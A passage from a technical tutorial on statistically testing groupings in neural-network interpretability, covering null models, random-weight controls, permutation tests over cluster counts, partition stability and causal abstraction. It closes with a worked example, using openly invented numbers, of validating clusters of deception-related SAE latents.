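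### Comparing with a null model

A null model is artificial data that share chosen properties with the real data but lack the structure in question. If the same analysis finds an equally strong pattern in the artificial data, the pattern is not evidence for that structure.

The null model should keep everything else that could produce the finding, such as group sizes, the spread of each variable, and the topics and templates of the texts. Amin gives an example in which an ordinary shuffle fails. It uses BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence each. Amin grouped the sentences by grammatical phenomenon and by whether they were grammatical, then measured how these groups organised a language model's activations. At nearly every layer, the result differed from the result with fully shuffled labels. But swapping the labels only within pairs, which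 keeps each group's subject matter, reproduced the original result. The groups differed in subject matter, and grammaticality contributed nothing measurable.

The artificial data must also go through the whole analysis, including the step that forms the groups. Saban's test of failure clusters skipped that step. *Multi-view fnirs identifies neurophysiological subtypes in post-stroke aphasia* (2026), a brain-imaging study, repeated it for each of 5,000 artificial datasets. Its null model shuffled 22 related measurements together, which preserved their relations within each patient, but shuffled the other 759 separately, which destroyed the correlations among them. Ordinary correlations could therefore make the real data beat the null model even if patients varied continuously and formed no subtypes.

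A particularly useful control is a copy of the neural network with random weights, which has the same architecture as the trained network and receives the same inputs but has learned nothing. Any pattern that appears equally strongly in both must come from the inputs, the architecture or the method of analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares this control to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many regions at once.

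Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a test. If $T$ is the score for the trained network and $T_b$ is the score for random network $b$ out of $B$, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

In one study, probes were trained on BERT, an older language model from Google, to recognise whether film reviews were positive. Probes at every layer clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on 20 randomly initialised copies of the model. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those on the middle layers passed this test. The negative results are hard to interpret because with 20 copies the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer fails if even one random copy matches it. Correcting for 12 layers would lower the threshold to 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 copies.

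Some common measures of SAE quality also fail to separate trained networks from random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings, SAEs for both kinds of network had similar reconstruction errors and similar scores for how well a language model could explain their latents. An analyst who groups such latents could get neatly labelled clusters from a network that has learned nothing. However, in *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, most of the tests that use labelled data favoured the trained network, although one favoured the random one.

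Random networks preserve a lot of information about their inputs. In the *SAEBench* comparison, probes trained directly on the activations were 84% accurate for the random network and 94% for the trained one. A higher score on a trained network than on a random one therefore shows that training made a difference, but that difference may not be the structure the analyst claims to have found.

Analysts must also decide which weights to randomise. To test whether Pythia-160m represents where places are, Méloux and colleagues kept its trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They randomised only the layers above, so the comparison measured what those layers add to the information already in the names. The trained network clearly outperformed the partly randomised one by the final layers.

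### Refitting and comparing partitions

If a partition reflects something lasting, a new sample should produce a similar one. Analysts can refit the clusters on resampled data and compare the results with the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of items. Suppose the data contain $N$ pairs, of which one partition puts $A$ pairs together, another puts $B$ together, and both put the same $S$ together. Then

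$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - AB/N}{(A+B)/2 - AB/N}$$

The term $AB/N$ is the number of pairs expected to be together in both partitions by chance. For example, if one partition of six items is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another is {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, then $N = 15$, $A = 6$, $B = 7$ and $S = 4$. The partitions agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, but the index is only 0.32 because most of that agreement would occur by chance.

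A low index shows that the particular groups depend heavily on the sample, but groups can have a high index without being meaningful. For example, if an analyst runs k-means with two clusters on points spread evenly between 0 and 1, it splits them near the middle every time. With two separate samples of 10,000 points, the splits differ by about 0.003 on average and the index is about 0.99, although the data contain no clusters. If the same points lay evenly around a circle, the split could fall at any angle and the index would be low.

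Real clusters can also give unstable partitions. If three equally distinct clusters lie at the corners of a triangle and the analyst asks for only two clusters, which pair gets merged may depend on chance.

The adjusted Rand index requires both partitions to cover the same items. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds have different latents, so the analyst must first match them one to one, usually by the similarity of their directions. Rumbelow's stability score for regions of activations relies on a similar matching. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether ablating a latent's match has the effect on the output that ablating the original would predict. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. None of 4,608 randomly rearranged pairs did, so the matching clearly carries information. But even among 512 strong matches in one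 layer of DINOv2, an image model, 208 failed, so similar directions are not enough to show that two latents are interchangeable.

### Choosing the level without biasing the test

An analyst who tries many levels and reports the best one will often find something by chance. With 20 independent levels and a 5% error rate at each, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

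The cleanest solution is to choose the grouping on one part of the data and test it on another. Amin did this with recordings from 32 mice, using four candidate groupings: stripe direction, stripe flicker rate, the mouse's running speed and random labels. A grouping had to reach $p \le 0.0125$ on half of a mouse's data (0.05 divided among the four candidates) and then $p \le 0.05$ on the other half. Direction passed the first step in 23 mice and both steps in 22. Random labels passed the first step in one mouse and failed the second. Picking the grouping with the highest score was less reliable. Doing this on each half of each mouse's data gave 64 winners, and 19 of them failed to win again with a significant score on the other half.

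Splitting the data does not protect against a flaw that both halves share. If one template generated all the deceptive prompts, clusters that reflect its wording will appear in both halves. Splitting by template, topic or source is therefore safer than splitting at random.

Fixing the level of grouping in advance avoids the bias and still uses all the data, but the level may be a bad choice, as two clusters would have been for Filan and colleagues.

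If the analyst needs all the data for the search, a permutation test can correct for the whole sweep:

1. Compute the score at every level for the real data and for many shuffled copies.
2. At each level, subtract the average of the shuffled scores and divide by their standard deviation, so that levels become comparable.
3. Keep the highest standardised score from the real data and the highest from each shuffled copy, whichever level it comes from.
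4. Calculate $p$ with the formula for random networks, using these highest scores.

Each shuffled copy gets the same 20 chances at a high score as the real data, which removes the advantage of searching. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies the same logic to a search over latents and notes that it doesn't matter which latent scores highest in each shuffle.

The permutation test also allows for correlation between levels. Splitting one of seven clusters to make eight leaves the other six unchanged, so if chance produces a high score with seven clusters, it will often produce one with eight. If the 20 scores are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14%, rather than the 64% for independent scores. Dividing the 5% error rate by 20 would require a score 2.8 standard deviations above average, when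 about 2.2 would be enough. The permutation test finds the right threshold because the shuffled scores have similar correlations.

A significant permutation test over a whole sweep can show that structure exists at some level, but it doesn't identify the right level, because the highest-scoring one may be only trivially ahead of the others. Neuroscientists use a related test to find clusters of neighbouring brain locations that respond to a stimulus. *A unified framework for spatially resolved cortical activation analysis* (2026) explains that the test's conclusions apply only to whole clusters, not to the locations inside them.

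### Testing a coarse description causally

A grouping can predict a network's behaviour perfectly and still misdescribe how the network works. To check for this, researchers intervene on the individual parts and see whether the grouped description predicts the result. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a coarse description passes this test. It requires that intervening on the parts and then grouping them give the same result as grouping them first and then making the corresponding intervention on the groups.

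Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, state the condition as

$$\tau\bigl(P_X^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\bigr) = P_Y^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}$$

for every permitted intervention $i$. The left side is the distribution of the detailed variables $X$ after the intervention, which the function $\tau$ then converts into coarse ones. The right side is the distribution of the coarse variables $Y$ after the matching coarse intervention, $\omega(i)$.

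Suppose two latents with values $a_1$ and $a_2$ affect a model's tendency to refuse a request. An analyst groups them by their total, $A = a_1 + a_2$, and describes the refusal score as $2A$. The table compares two networks.

| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Total $A$ | Predicted score $2A$ | Network 1: $2a_1 + 2a_2$ | Network 2: $3a_1 + a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
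| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

In network 1, setting the total to 4 always gives a score of 8, however the analyst divides it between the latents, so the description passes. In network 2, the same total gives 8, 12 or 4 depending on how it is divided, so the description fails. If the two latents always had equal values on ordinary text, the description would fit both networks perfectly, and only an intervention could reveal the difference.

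The analyst can fix the description of network 2 by using the weighted total $3a_1 + a_2$, or by allowing only interventions that give both latents the same value. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) similarly stresses that one of its examples of averaging a group of variables works only if nobody intervenes on the variables one at a time. If an intervention sets only $a_1$, the total can still vary with $a_2$, so no single value of $A$ describes the intervention.

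Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example of a grouping that fails. Trials of diets that raised total cholesterol reached opposite conclusions about heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which raises the risk, with HDL, which was thought to lower it, so the effect depended on which of the two a diet raised.

Even the direction of cause and effect between two averages can depend on the intervention. In an example from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), $X$ is the average of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $Y$ is the average of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. $X_1$ affects $Y_1$, and $Y_2$ affects $X_2$. Raising $X$ through $X_1$ changes $Y$, so $X$ seems to cause $Y$, but raising $Y$ through $Y_2$ changes $X$, so $Y$ seems to be the cause.

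To test whether a simpler algorithm is a valid abstraction of a large network, researchers usually swap activations. They run the network on one input, replace the activations that supposedly represent one of the algorithm's variables with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange-intervention accuracy. A map from activations to the algorithm's variables determines what they swap.

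This test becomes worthless if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove under fairly weak assumptions that for any network and any algorithm, some map makes the two match. In practice, their maps reached 100% accuracy for randomly initialised language models on the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. Those models cannot do the task, so the match came from the complicated map. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but the test may then miss variables that the network represents nonlinearly.

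Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler during training. Reporting accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, for both trained and random networks, would therefore be more informative than a single accuracy score.

If ablating a group leaves the output unchanged, that is only weak evidence that the group has no role. In experiments that Méloux and colleagues cite, ablating an important component had little effect on the output because other parts of the network could perform the same function.

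### Deriving the right scale

Some researchers hope to derive the right level of aggregation from the network instead of choosing it. Their main inspiration is renormalisation, which physicists use to explain why the large-scale behaviour of a material depends on few of its microscopic details. In a simple model of a magnet, each atom points up or down. A physicist divides the atoms into small blocks, replaces each block with its average or majority direction, rescales the result and repeats. Some properties of the model grow with each repetition, while others fade and can safely be ignored at large scales.

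Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a research programme that would apply this idea to neural networks. They distinguish the limit on detail that a network acquires in training from the limit that an analyst imposes, for example by choosing an SAE's dictionary size. A good analysis would match the two and, ideally, come with a guarantee about how much the discarded detail could affect the output. They compare renormalisation to feature splitting in SAEs, but doubt that dictionary size is itself a natural scale. They expect that different theories may identify different scales in the same network. They describe what a solution would need, but do not yet provide a method for finding the right level.

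Deciding what belongs in a block may be the hardest step. In a magnet, neighbouring atoms interact most, so blocks of neighbours are the obvious choice. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) discusses how to choose blocks when neighbours can't be assumed to interact most, and describes an approach that merges the neurons with the most strongly correlated activity.

In *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) trained two autoencoders that represented each image of a handwritten digit with 128 numbers, then averaged neighbouring numbers in blocks until only three were left. A simple classifier given all 128 numbers recognised the digits more than 90% of the time for both autoencoders. After the averaging, the digits still formed visible clusters only for the autoencoder whose training had pushed the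 representations towards a chosen direction. Ascárate and colleagues interpret this as a difference between ordered and disordered phases, as in physics. But the classifier's accuracy shows that the other autoencoder also held the information about the digits, and the averaging discarded it. An ordinary autoencoder has no reason to put related numbers next to each other, so averaging different groups of numbers might preserve different information.

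Brain recordings provide better evidence that the composition of the blocks matters. Amin averaged neurons in blocks of 32, subtracted the slope for random subsets, and measured how much of the effect of direction remained. All the blocks were the same size, so any difference is a zoning effect, meaning that it comes from which neurons were grouped together.

| How Amin formed the blocks | Effect kept in one recording | Range over eight recordings |
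|---|---|---|
| By preferred direction of motion | 113% | 41% to 144% |
| By preferred orientation of the stripes | 96% | 27% to 108% |
| By position in the brain | 17% | 8% to 85% |
| At random | 6% | 3% to 90% |

Blocks based on preferred direction kept the most of the effect in every recording. Blocks based on orientation mix neurons that prefer opposite directions, because stripes moving left and right have the same orientation. These blocks lost most of the effect in some recordings where neurons strongly preferred one direction over its opposite. Blocks based on position did little better than chance, even though position is the natural choice for a map.

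Sorting neurons by direction and then finding an effect of direction could be circular, so Amin also sorted the neurons using half of the data and measured the effect on the other half. In all eight recordings, direction-based blocks still kept more than random blocks of neurons with similar firing rates and reliability. The best blocks for studying direction may not be the best for other questions, so one grouping is less likely to suit them all.

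### When dependence on scale is information

A change across levels can be informative rather than an error. For example, the measured length of a coastline increases as the ruler gets shorter, because a shorter ruler follows more of the bays. No single length is correct, but the rate of increase shows how jagged the coast is.

*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) applies this idea to the brain. Treating a neuron as a single unit is like measuring a coast with a long ruler, because it misses the smaller parts within the neuron's branches that do their own nonlinear processing. A model of whole neurons can accurately describe how the recorded signals relate to each other and still leave out the computation inside each cell. Rumbelow's experiment with coloured words showed something similar in a language model, where coarse and fine regions captured different properties of the prompts.

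Tuson and colleagues trust only results for the smallest meaningful unit. This is persuasive for questions about those units, such as whether poorer people visit hospital more often, but less so for neural networks, which have no agreed smallest unit, and for questions about how parts work together.

The simulation by Li and colleagues shows why neither view should be the default. Their exponent changed with the bin width while the neurons stayed the same, so the change alone gave no new information about how the neurons were organised. A change across levels is more likely to reflect the network if it reappears in new data, differs from the change in a suitable null model and predicts the results of interventions.

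### The six checks applied to one finding

Suppose an analyst reports that a model has eight clusters of deception-related latents. The analyst selected 400 latents that respond more strongly to deceptive replies than to honest ones, tried every number of clusters from 2 to 21, and kept eight because it had the highest silhouette score. The table gives invented results for five of the 20 cluster counts.

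| Clusters | Silhouette score | Average score in shuffled data | Adjusted Rand index between refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

**Sweep.** Eight clusters beat three by only 0.01, so the choice of eight already looks weak.

**Random regrouping.** One of the eight clusters seems to specialise in lies about the model's own actions, which it detects with an AUROC of 0.84. The analyst regroups the latents into eight clusters 1,000 times, keeping similar latents together, and the best cluster each time scores between 0.80 and 0.86. With random groups, the best scores are between 0.62 and 0.70. Similar latents therefore carry related information, but the original boundaries work about as well as others that keep similar latents together.

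**Null model.** The analyst shuffles the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among replies on the same topic, then selects and clusters latents again. The shuffled scores rise with the number of clusters. After subtracting the shuffled average, the grouping into three clusters scores highest, at 0.18, compared with 0.07 for the grouping into eight. An SAE trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model also produces close counterparts of two of the eight clusters, which respond to quotation marks and numbers.

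**Refitting.** Three clusters reappear almost unchanged in new samples, while eight do not.

**Selection.** The shuffled scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 at each level, so the score for eight clusters is 2.3 standard deviations above the shuffled mean and the score for three is 6 above. The best level reaches at least 2.3 in 90 of 999 shuffled copies, so the corrected $p$ for eight clusters is 0.091. No copy reaches 6, so the corrected $p$ for three is 0.001. The three-cluster grouping also stands out most in a separate set of replies written from different templates.

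The analyst intervenes on each of the three clusters by halving its total activation in several ways, each of which suppresses different latents. For one cluster, the share of deceptive replies falls from 30% to between 16% and 19%, whichever latents are suppressed. For another, the share falls to 12% or rises to 38%, depending on the latents, so the cluster's total activation is not a valid causal variable. For the last cluster, the share does not change, perhaps because the model does not use the cluster or because other latents can replace it.

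The analyst can now claim that these latents form three reproducible groups, and that one group affects deceptive replies as a unit in the interventions tested. Both claims cover only one SAE, so the analyst would still have to repeat the work with other dictionary sizes before describing the groups as a property of the model.
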